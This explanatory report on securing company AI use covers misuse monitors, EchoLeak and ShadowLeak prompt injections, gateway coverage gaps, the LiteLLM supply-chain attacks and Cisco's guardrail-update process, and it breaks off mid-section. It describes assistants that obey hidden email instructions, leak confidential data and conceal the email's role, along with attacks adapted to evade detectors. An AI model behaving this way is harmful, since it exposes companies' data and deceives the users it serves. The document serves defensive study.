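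A probe inside the model, like Anthropic's, can also miss attacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that flagged only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions. Without monitoring, attackers had succeeded at 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of those 77.

Judging whole sessions is the natural answer to mosaic prompts, but the gateway has to be able to link the requests that belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, split 91 harmful programming tasks into innocent-looking parts and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. In the main test, a monitor that pooled everyone's requests and had exact information about what each one supplied could stop every attack only by refusing 22% of the harmless requests. With added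 information about whose answers ended up together, it would not have to refuse any harmless requests. A monitor that tracked each identity separately stopped no attacks when attackers used fresh identities.

A gateway for employees is close to the favourable case, because each person has a verified credential and can't easily get another. Two colleagues could still share answers, or one could ask some of the questions from a private account at home. Customer-facing applications are harder, because a gateway like PayPal's can't distinguish customers unless the application passes on an identifier.

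The gateway also has to store and compare prompts, which reduces privacy and takes computing power. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) limits the delay by sending only rare, suspicious groups of requests to a second monitor. This caught more misuse, and caught it earlier, than judging sessions separately, but it worked less well as the volume of harmless traffic grew. More history may not be enough by itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent spread a covert task over many code changes. Monitors that were simply given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

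A company can sometimes guard agents without judging meaning. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions, such as payments to new accounts, if it sees every action and can stop any of them. Few gateways meet that condition, because many of an agent's actions never pass through them.

### What defenders conclude about testing

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks. The researchers conclude that testing against a small, fixed set of known attacks gives a false sense of security. They recommend automated attacks as a minimum, along with skilled human testers who know how the defence works. Even then, a good result shows only that the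 testers failed to break the defence. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

In a small test reported in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, for example, one of Munirathinam's (2026) own detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of 20 once the attacks were adapted to how it worked. In a separate test, his full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks that had defeated another of his detectors. But those attacks targeted only that one detector, so the result doesn't show how the full set would do against an attacker who had studied all of the detectors.

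Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy specify which errors it tolerates, at what rate, in what use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. A rule that the gateway must never leak customer data leaves all of this out. A security team could instead require that the filter wrongly block at most one in 2,000 ordinary requests, and that testers who know its design get customer data past it in at most one in 100 attempts. The team could also name the person who must act when either limit is exceeded.

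## EchoLeak: an attack outside the company gateway's view

A company can set limits like these only for traffic that passes through its own gateway. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs, searches a customer's files and calls its model within Microsoft's service, so this traffic never passes through the customer's gateway. In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could make Copilot leak a company's confidential data by sending one email.

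The security start-up Aim Security found the flaw, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the company and cannot query its Copilot. The attacker emails an employee instructions meant for the assistant. When the employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieves the email along with the internal documents, and the model follows the instructions. As soon as the employee's application displays the answer, confidential details go to the attacker's server. Security specialists call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open a link or an attachment.

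Copilot could read nearly everything the employee could. *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, from the United Nations University, lists emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations.

Microsoft had trained a classifier to detect injected instructions, but it did not stop the email. Two safeguards on Copilot's answer also failed. One removed links to outside websites, and the other let the application load content only from approved sites. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would not have known where the problem came from.

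The repair took five months. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that this was very long for such a flaw. He said it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June.

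Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and nobody has reported a real attack that used it. Customers would have found it hard to check whether they had been affected, because the answers concealed the email's role. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but only the researchers who reported it are known to have carried it out.

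Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings assume that the attacker needs no privileges and no action from the victim.

### An innocent question and a hostile email

The employee's question contained nothing harmful, so a guardrail that screened only what staff type would have correctly allowed it. An identity check would also have passed, because the employee had permission to read the files. Even a good data-loss detector might not have flagged the answer, because a manager who asks about unpublished results expects to see them. The problems were where the data went next and that a stranger's text could influence its destination.

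A company that builds its own assistant therefore has to screen both the user's question and the documents the assistant retrieves. This means checking far more text, which brings more false alarms.

Defenders can have more time to check retrieved text than live prompts. An email may sit in a mailbox for days before an assistant retrieves it, so a slow but powerful detector can scan it on arrival without keeping anyone waiting. The company would still need to scan the email again after updating the detector, because the first scan would have covered only the attacks known at the time.

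### Assistants that never call the gateway

Applications that a company writes itself use its gateway because its developers configure them to. An assistant built into purchased software normally uses the model and connection its vendor chose. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and many other office products now include an assistant. A gateway's dashboard can therefore show that it screened every request it received even when much of the company's AI use bypasses the gateway.

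A later case, ShadowLeak, was even harder for the customer to see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how a hostile email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, when connected to a Gmail account, find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The agent sent the data from the provider's side, so the employee's browser and the company's monitoring software might have no trace of it, whereas in EchoLeak the employee's own application made the connection, which the company's network equipment might have recorded. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it. Like EchoLeak, ShadowLeak was a demonstration with no publicly known victims.

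A company that buys such an assistant can still decide which mailboxes and folders the assistant may search. It can ask the vendor what the assistant logs and whether customers can export those logs. It can also plant a dummy secret in a test account, send that account a harmless imitation of an attack, and see whether the secret leaks.

Bought assistants are only one of the gaps in a gateway's coverage.

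| Gap | An example | What the gateway sees |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | An employee pastes the client list into a private chatbot account on a phone | Nothing |
| Tools on a laptop | A coding agent runs a command that deletes a folder | Perhaps the model's request to run it, but not the command itself |
| Actions after the answer | A program that an agent started keeps running overnight | The answer, but nothing the program does later |
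| Conversations between agents | A purchasing agent passes a task to a supplier's agent | Only the model calls that the company's own agent sends through the gateway |

EchoLeak also belongs in the third row. The application leaked the data by displaying Copilot's answer, and Copilot never used a tool to send the data.

### Which of an agent's actions a control can check

The November 2026 guardscope study by Toyoda and colleagues measured this kind of gap for agents. Its software reads the source code of a security control and predicts which of the 15 paths the control can check. It then makes an agent carry out 15 test actions and compares the control's log with the record of a separate sensor in the operating system's kernel. Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs or use the network. The sensor is needed because a control cannot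 log an action that never reached it.

The test actions come from a script, without a language model, so they are the same for every control. Toyoda and colleagues tried eight arrangements, from no control to one inside the kernel, using two agent programs and real products such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

One arrangement combined the agent program's own permission checks with a gateway. It checked all seven tool calls in the test, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. These wrote files, started programs, read credentials or connected directly to the network.

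ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls.

| Type of action | Number in the test | Checked by permission checks plus gateway | Checked by ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Together they should have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues ran them separately. A second gateway would have added much less. By Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, five of the 15 paths escape any combination of arrangements outside the kernel, including jobs that an agent hands to the computer's scheduler and programs that keep running after the call that started them ends.

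Control in the kernel has little information about what an action is for. It can detect that a program opened the payroll file, but not which tool or conversation led to it. A company could use it to keep an agent out of the payroll folder altogether, but not to allow access only when the payroll manager asks.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the findings about the other 11 come from analysis, not measurement. "Checked" means only that the action reached the control, and a badly written rule could still have approved it. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tests whether one policy produces the same decision wherever a company applies it. The tests found a disagreement, caused by a preliminary formatting check at one of the four points. A company that adds controls to cover more paths therefore also has to test that they agree.

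### Why prompt injection may never go away

A better classifier might have caught the EchoLeak email, but David C argues that better classifiers will not remove the underlying weakness. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using access rights the attacker lacks. Copilot fits this description because it could open company files that the outsider could not.

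Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is serving. An LLM can't make that check reliably, so David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". Researchers are trying to detect injections, train models to prioritize instructions over data, and mark which text is data. In his view, all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself doesn't make. He advises companies to assume that some risk of injection will remain whatever precautions they take, and to consider not using an LLM where they can't accept that risk.

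He also draws a warning from SQL injection. These attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were behind most websites and few developers had protected them. Programmers had a complete fix, but it still took about a decade of breaches before safer habits and tools made the attacks rare. Companies are now adding LLMs to most of their software without a complete fix for prompt injection.

This argument is based on how today's models work, so it leaves open what a future model might learn to separate. The proofs about outside filters don't settle that either, because they concern only detectors. Gruss is somewhat more hopeful. He blames the practice of mixing trusted and untrusted text in one "thought process", and thinks that new models or redesigned applications could end it. His company was selling interim protection, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but the National Cyber Security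 Centre, which has nothing to sell, makes much the same diagnosis.

OWASP's current guidance also assumes that attacks will sometimes succeed. In the foundation's September 2026 statement on its new list of risks, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advises "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do (OWASP, 2026). As the security vendor ReversingLabs points out, the new list moves "excessive agency", which means giving systems more tools, permissions or independence than their work requires, from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in the same statement that this is the risk on which expert opinion and recorded incidents agree most clearly. The case for spending money on it is therefore stronger than for prompt injection, which experts rank far higher than it would rank on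 incidents alone.

OWASP's *Input threats*, a separate online guide, applies this to agents. It recommends limiting tool calls more tightly for agents that read untrusted content, and storing a record of every action where the agent can't alter it.

### EchoLeak with other controls in place

Willison (2025) calls the combination behind EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. A company can try to remove any of the three. Suppose the injection filter has missed the hostile email sent to a finance manager at the insurance company, and the manager then asks Copilot for the unpublished quarterly results.

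**Least privilege** means giving a program only the access its task needs, so that a successful attack does less harm. If Copilot could search only the finance folder for this question, the attacker might still get the quarterly results but not the manager's messages about redundancies.

David C describes a stricter version, which he credits to an online exchange between two developers. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. The sender of the email has no right to read any of the company's files, so Copilot would lose access to them as soon as the email entered the prompt. This would stop the attack, but it would also block some useful requests. For example, Copilot could no longer tell the manager whether a supplier's emailed invoice matched the contract on file, because reading the invoice would remove its access to the contract.

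**Separating untrusted text from commands** can be done weakly or strongly. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside text in labels and instructing the model never to obey anything between them. They believe a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Labels make injection harder, but the model still reads the labelled text and may follow it, so it is uncertain whether they would stop the attack in a rerun.

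A stronger design takes the decision away from the model that reads the email. CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses only the user's request to determine which actions are allowed, and enforces rules on where data may go. The manager asked for a set of figures and didn't mention an outside website, so ordinary software would refuse the transfer whatever instructions the email contained. A company could also keep outside email out of prompts that draw on confidential files. Microsoft's patches reportedly added such an option for some situations. The manager would then get the results safely but would have to ask about emails separately.

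**Limits on where data can be sent** work even if the model has followed all the email's instructions. Copilot would still collect the results and write its compromised answer, but the application would block any request to the attacker's server. The manager would see an odd answer or a missing picture, and the data would stay inside the company.

Microsoft already had such a limit, but it failed because one of the approved sites was a Microsoft service that would forward requests to other addresses. Any approved site that does this can defeat the limit. In the rerun, it would be safer for the application to load nothing from outside when it displays an answer, and the manager would lose little more than some pictures. The guardscope tests support strict limits of this kind. When Toyoda and colleagues closed every route to the network except the gateway, both of the test actions that tried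 to connect directly failed.

**A tool allow-list** names the tools an assistant may use for a task and refuses the rest. It would have made no difference to EchoLeak, because Copilot already could not send email by itself and the data leaked when the answer was displayed. The control is still worth having. An assistant that could send email would have given the attacker a much simpler way to extract data, and one that could also make payments would have put more than data at risk. However, an assistant with no tools for sending data may still have other ways to send it.

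**Human approval** played no part in the real attack, because displaying an answer did not count as an action that needed consent. If the application had asked the manager whether it could load content from an outside address, a busy manager would probably have agreed, because the address belonged to a Microsoft service. A useful request would have to show what was about to leave, for instance "This will send your unpublished revenue figures to an address outside the company". Even then, people who see such requests many times a day soon stop reading them. OWASP's guide places human checks before irreversible steps, which would keep the requests fairly rare. Sending confidential data outside the company is irreversible, so it would call for a check.

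Of the five controls, only the stricter forms of least privilege and separation would have kept the private files away from the hostile email. A sound limit on where data can be sent takes the least effort of the controls that would have stopped the leak. For a bought product such as Copilot, the vendor has to build most of that limit.

### What a filter still adds

Filters can't end prompt injection, but they do reduce the number of attempts that succeed. Suppose 1,000 emails with hidden instructions reach a company in a year, and its other controls stop 80% of the attacks that get as far as the model. Without a filter, 200 would succeed. With a filter that caught 90% of the emails, 100 would reach the model and 20 would succeed. Few other measures cut successful attacks by nine-tenths without taking useful functions away from staff, although a filter also blocks some harmless messages.

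A filter catches skilled attacks less often than clumsy ones, but the arithmetic assumes it catches both equally often. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which screen requests to websites for known attacks. It describes both as a safety net at best, and no substitute for an application that is secure in itself. A filter would probably stop nearly all attacks that people copy from one another and far fewer of the carefully prepared ones.

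Attackers can also test their attacks on a widely sold product without alerting their target. OWASP recommends limiting how often each user can query a model, and calculates that an attack needing 10,000 tries would take about a week at one a minute, which gives a watchful company time to notice the early failures. But anyone can subscribe to Copilot and practise on their own account. The failures would then appear only in Microsoft's records, and the first email to reach the insurance company could be one that already works. It would probably work on other Copilot customers too, since they rely on the same filter.

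The other controls can fail as well. Microsoft's list of approved sites was ordinary software of the kind David C recommends, with no language model to confuse, and it still had a flaw. If the filter had caught the email, that flaw would have done no harm.

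## LiteLLM in 2026: when the gateway itself is attacked

Like any software, a gateway can have flaws, and a flaw can expose every application behind it. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway from a company of the same name. The company says the gateway lets programs call more than 100 models in OpenAI's format and can redirect failed calls. Some teams install it as a library in their Python programs, while others run it as a shared server, the LiteLLM proxy. In 2026, the company found that the gateway's guardrail logs could expose credentials, researchers found serious flaws in its access checks, and attackers twice published malicious versions of it.

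### Why a gateway is worth attacking

The proxy keeps its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one database. As *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, points out, a break-in at one server exposes all of them. A thief can then use the keys from any computer, bypassing the gateway's guardrails, budgets and logs. Criminals use stolen accounts to run models at the victim's expense, a practice security specialists call LLMjacking.

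If a company also stores prompts and responses at its gateway, an intruder can read them. At the insurance company, the intruder could read customers' complaints, bank details and draft letters from every assistant. An intruder with administrator access could also switch off the guardrails. None of this requires sending a prompt, so even a perfect detector would not catch it.

### March: a leak through the guardrails, then a malicious release

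On 18 March, LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that guardrails could leak credentials. Companies can add their own guardrails to LiteLLM, and the gateway logs what each one returns. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short verdict, the log could include the request's headers, which identify the caller and can contain a key in plain text. LiteLLM failed to remove these headers before logging. The keys could appear in spending logs, which some administrators can read, and in any outside monitoring system that received the same data.

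This leak exposed keys only to people who already had access to the logs or the monitoring system, and it did not let anyone bypass the gateway's access checks. LiteLLM listed the leak's duration as unknown and advised users to upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later and replace any keys that might have been logged.

Six days later, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. A company that followed this advice that morning could have installed one of them. This was a supply-chain attack, meaning the attackers reached their victims through software the victims trusted.

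*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traces the attack to Trivy, an open-source security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM ran Trivy whenever it built its own software, and three weaknesses let the attackers go further. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, it ran the scan in the same environment as its other build steps, and it kept long-lived credentials for publishing releases in that environment, where the compromised scanner could read them. The attackers then uploaded their packages straight to PyPI, so the source code in LiteLLM's public repository stayed clean.

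LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware looked for, including cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and secrets in programs' settings. Version 1.82.8 was the worse of the two. Installing it was enough to trigger the malware, even if no program ever used LiteLLM, as Willison (2026) explained the same day in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

The victims therefore included many machines that were not gateways. Build machines, which companies use to assemble and test software automatically, install packages many times a day and often hold the passwords needed to deploy new software.

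### Flaws in the gateway's access checks

After the March attack, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the proxy and began paying outside researchers who reported flaws. LiteLLM disclosed several flaws in the following months, and other researchers published ones they had found.

| Disclosed | Flaw | Which gateways it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | A caller could bypass authentication | Those with an optional sign-in method switched on |
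| 29 April | SQL injection in the code that checks callers' keys | Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 |
| 1 June | A caller could reach management functions without signing in | Those that met three specific conditions |
| 9 September | Connections for agents' tools accepted arbitrary credentials | Hundreds on the public internet |
| 27 October | An outsider could become an administrator | Those with an enterprise licence |

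The fix for SQL injection works only where programmers apply it, and LiteLLM's programmers had missed a place in the code that checks whether a caller may use the gateway.

The security company Wiz reported the September flaw. Shriki (2026) writes in *Off Guard* that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key. Operators had left these nearly 300 gateways open, so a fix to LiteLLM's code would not necessarily have protected them.

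Wiz also found that a signed-in user could take full control of the machine through LiteLLM's custom guardrails. Administrators can write these guardrails as code, which the gateway then runs. This makes them flexible, but a person who can change a guardrail may be able to run any program on the machine that holds the stored keys.

### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline publishes malware

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second malicious release to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental internal system for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

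On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used it. The agent system held a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, because the agents needed to propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, though staff could have provided one limited to proposing changes. With it, the attacker could control every repository, and soon obtained two engineers' tokens as well.

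The attacker first tried to get an altered release process approved in the normal way, but failed because few people could approve changes to it. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pointed the release process at a malicious copy of the code.

A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week because it was publishing fixes more often than usual. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release, so the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this might have been easier to notice in the logs.

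On 21 October at about 11:40 UTC, LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. The team learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI had frozen the package by 13:23, but the Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the gateway, stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to them.

This malware targeted gateways more directly. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it took provider keys from the LiteLLM proxy's database, as well as cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the tokens of AI coding tools. It also installed a back door, so the attacker might still have access after the package was removed.

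LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack was incomplete. According to the Korean post, the company first believed that the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an exposed gateway. Two days after the attack, Jensen and Wang replaced this explanation with the one about the master key. Companies responding to a supplier's incident should therefore expect the stated cause to change, and replace their keys without waiting for a final report.

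### Why the repairs made after March did not stop October

| Installation | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on an earlier version | Safe | Safe |
| Installed the newest version from PyPI while the malicious one was available | Exposed | Exposed |
| Fetched and ran the official Docker image labelled "latest" during the attack | Safe | Exposed |
| Used LiteLLM's private enterprise release | Not yet available | Safe |

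The official Docker image was not affected in March because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. In October the attacker controlled the process that built the image, so a company that had relied on Docker for safety in March could be compromised.

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps, began replacing permanent publishing passwords with short-lived credentials, and pinned more of its build tools. It also started signing its Docker images so users could check that an image came from LiteLLM. These were sensible responses to an attack in which an outsider stole a password and uploaded a package directly.

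In October, the attacker sent commands to the genuine pipeline, which could obtain its publishing credentials in the usual way and sign the malicious release like any other. A signature proves who produced a package, but not that its contents are safe.

The weak point was also outside the system LiteLLM had repaired. An experimental tool held a credential that could rewrite the release process, and the owner's account could override controls meant to restrict it. Revoking one key in May would have broken the attack chain with almost no effort. A token limited to proposing changes might have done the same.

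### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, and replaced its signing key. In November it moved to keyless signing, which leaves no permanently stored key for attackers to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still sign a malicious release.

It also introduced a private registry, which gives customers fixes for the most severe flaws before the flaws become public. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that anyone can now ask an AI model which flaw a public patch repairs. They assume that attacks, which used to follow the published warning, now follow the release of the fix.

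LiteLLM had tried this with the enterprise flaw in the table above. It completed the fix on 6 October, offered it privately to enterprise customers and published it on 27 October. The company considers the pilot a success, but it ran a week longer than planned because staff struggled to confirm that every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it. Engineers also had to build, test and publish each release twice. The malicious release came during these weeks of heavy release work. Neither report attributes the relaxed approval rule to the pilot, but the overlap shows how one security measure can strain the people who run another.

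The pilot was an easy case because the flaw affected only customers who could get the private fix. If the next severe flaw affects everyone, users of the free version will run vulnerable gateways for weeks without knowing it, while every customer with the fix can work out what it repairs. Jensen and colleagues say they are considering how to include free users. A public fix isn't clearly better for those users, since it helps attackers as soon as it appears.

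The security company Trail of Bits has also reviewed LiteLLM's code, in a programme it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM announced on 23 November that the review had finished and that fixes would follow over three to four weeks, so some are probably still to come.

### How long, how many and how much harm

LiteLLM says the March packages were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI (2026) reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Both figures are meant to describe roughly the same period. PyPI's is probably more reliable because PyPI ran the quarantine.

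Longer figures measure different periods. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, a range that includes the time until the packages were fully deleted. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) cites a Google investigation that put the window at more than six hours. A company deciding which machines to check should use the longest window, because missing a theft does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

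Even the shorter windows are long for such a popular package. PyPI estimates about 1,700 installations of LiteLLM a minute, 40% to 50% of which fetched the newest version automatically. At that rate, a malicious version would have been installed roughly 100,000 to 130,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. Many of these would be repeat installations by the same build machines, so there would be fewer victims than installations.

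In August, researchers published analyses of the stolen data. Hudson Rock (2026), a security company, examined an archive of 433,909 files and traced 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 company domains, an average of 48 records per domain. Another firm, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline count nearly matches the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so it probably counts files or single runs rather than separate pipelines.

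The Hacker News (2026) warns that CloudSEK's totals "are not a victim count". CloudSEK inferred whose computers the captured files came from, mainly using machine names and the addresses of people who had changed the code. These matches can be wrong, and they can miss victims because many records contain no name, email or domain that would identify an owner (GitGuardian, 2026). A later report by Hudson Rock calls the material "LiteLLM/Trivy data", so some of it may have come from the earlier attack on Trivy.

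If an organisation has been matched correctly, the files are good evidence that attackers took data from its systems, but they don't show that anyone used it. Some stolen passwords would have expired, and some organisations would have replaced theirs in time. Hudson Rock suggests that the thefts helped attackers prepare later ransomware attacks, but a company could appear in both the archive and a later attack by coincidence.

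The October evidence is in some ways more direct, though it covers fewer organisations. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach, which confirms attempted misuse. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, though companies often take longer than five days to find one and many never announce it.

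### How to limit the damage

A company can limit the damage from stolen keys by having its keys expire. If cloud credentials lasted an hour, one stolen at noon would have expired by the time the October attacker was testing others. But a back door could keep stealing new credentials, so the company would also have to replace the infected machine. Where a provider offers only permanent keys, the company can give each application its own key with a low spending limit, and practise replacing all of them in a day.

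Pinning would have prevented both malicious installations. A company should pin a Docker image by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different image. It can also wait a few days before installing a new version, since both attacks were over within hours.

But waiting is dangerous when the new version repairs a flaw that attackers can find by reading the fix. A reasonable compromise is to delay installing ordinary releases but quickly apply security fixes to the version already in use. LiteLLM published October's enterprise fix for four release lines, so most customers could install it without moving to the newest version.

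Before installing either kind of release, the company can compare the package with the public source code. The comparison would probably have exposed both attacks, because the malicious code in March never entered the main repository and the October release came from a different repository. A signature check would not have stopped the October release.

The leak through guardrail logs is a reason to store less data. A custom guardrail should return a verdict and a category, not the request it checked. If a company keeps full prompts for investigations, it can store them outside the gateway, with separate access controls, and delete them early. An attacker who stole the gateway's database would then get the keys but not the conversations.

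Administration should also be separate from request handling. Applications need to send requests to the gateway, but almost nobody needs access to the part that changes keys, users and guardrails. If only a few administrators' computers could connect to that part, the flaw disclosed in June would have been much harder to exploit. Custom guardrail code should be separate too, and a company can run it on another machine that holds no provider keys.

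Finally, a company needs a way to work without its gateway. For a company that had installed version 1.107.0, the safe response would have been to shut the gateway down, which stops every application behind it. Faults can also stop a gateway. LiteLLM reports that in April, a gateway that briefly lost its database connection could freeze for 30 to 120 seconds, long enough for the software supervising it to treat it as failed and shut it down. In September, one customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory because a step added to hide credentials in the records of failed calls made those records roughly double in size with every retry.

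One option is a second gateway, ideally a different product, with its own keys and a copy of the most important rules. A cheaper option is to let a few essential applications call a provider directly, using emergency keys that stay disabled until needed. Direct calls bypass the company's guardrails, so they are safer for a tool that summarises public news than for the claims assistant. If the claims assistant stays offline, claims handlers may have to write their own letters for a day.

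### One guarded point or many scattered keys

Without a gateway, an attacker who breaks into one application gets only that application's keys. Suppose a company has 200 applications, each with a 1% chance of leaking its keys in a year, so an average of two leak each year. If they all used a gateway that also had a 1% chance of a break-in, the average would still be two a year, but all 200 would leak at once, about once a century. By this measure, a gateway is safer only if it is harder to break into than a typical application.

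That is achievable, because a company can protect one server much better than 200 applications. It can also replace the gateway's keys from one list, whereas when keys are scattered, some tend to be forgotten, as LiteLLM's was in May. But losing everything at once may be far worse than 200 separate losses, so a company that can't give its gateway proper attention should at least divide it, for example into one gateway for customers' data and another for everything else, with no shared keys or administrators.

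Spreading keys across applications also offers less protection than the calculation suggests, because many applications install the same packages. In March, teams that had LiteLLM inside their own programs could all be exposed at the same time, while companies with one official Docker gateway were safe. In October, the Docker gateways were at risk too. A single gateway pinned to an earlier version would have avoided both malicious releases and left its operators only one installation to check.

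## Cisco's update system: turning new attacks into new filters

Companies that were slow to update LiteLLM escaped both malicious releases, but a guardrail becomes less effective if it goes too long without an update. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as attackers changed their methods.

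Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* how Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, keeps its guardrails current. They assume that attackers can get past every current detector under some conditions. They compare guardrails to antivirus software, which limits harm by reacting quickly but cannot promise immunity.

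If they are right, the speed of repair matters as much as accuracy. Suppose attackers try a new technique 100 times a day. One vendor's detector catches 60 attempts a day, but the vendor takes 30 days to repair it, so 1,200 attempts get through. Another vendor's detector catches 20 a day, but the vendor repairs it in two days, so only 160 get through.

### How Cisco ranks a newly reported attack

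Suppose a researcher posts a preprint about a prompt laid out like a maintenance form, which makes assistants reveal their system prompts. Every night, Cisco's software collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, so it should find the preprint within a day. Analysts can also add reports by hand. The software then gives each report a priority score:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

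The weights add up to 3, so if each term runs from 0 to 5, the score does too.

| Term | What it measures | The maintenance form | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | Cisco's priority for the attack technique, based on how likely and how harmful it is | 4 | 4 |
| *M* | Its priority for the affected models or applications, which is higher for likelier targets | 4 | 2 |
| *S* | The credibility of the source | 2 | 2 |
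| *E* | How easily attackers can use the technique, and how easily Cisco can write a signature or find training data for it | 5 | 2.5 |

The contributions add up to 10.5, so the score is 3.5. The source's credibility counts as much as the technique, and Cisco rates preprints low because they lack peer review and some are only theoretical. If a trusted security company had reported the same attack and earned an *S* of 5, the score would be 4.5.

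The last term combines how dangerous an attack is with how easily a signature can catch it, so an attack that no signature could catch gets a lower score even if it does more harm. This makes sense if the aim is to fix as much as possible quickly, but it may delay fixes for the hardest attacks.

A technique that isn't on Cisco's list gets the lowest value for *T*. If that value is 0, the maintenance form's score falls to about 2.2, so the formula can rank an attack lower because it is new. Cisco reduces this risk by updating the list regularly and letting analysts add reports.

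Reports above a threshold, which Swanda and colleagues do not specify, go to an analyst, and the software archives the rest. A language model drafts a summary of how the attack works, which models it affects and whether a signature might catch it. The analyst checks the draft against the original report, looks for detectors that already cover the attack, and considers which harmless prompts a new rule might block.

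For the maintenance form, an analyst could write a signature in YARA, a language for describing malware patterns. The signature might require the form's heading and two of its unusual phrases to appear together, so that it wouldn't block real maintenance forms. Other software can create training examples for a classifier by inserting hundreds of harmful requests into the form, so Cisco doesn't have to wait for attackers to supply them.

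### What Cisco knows about each prompt

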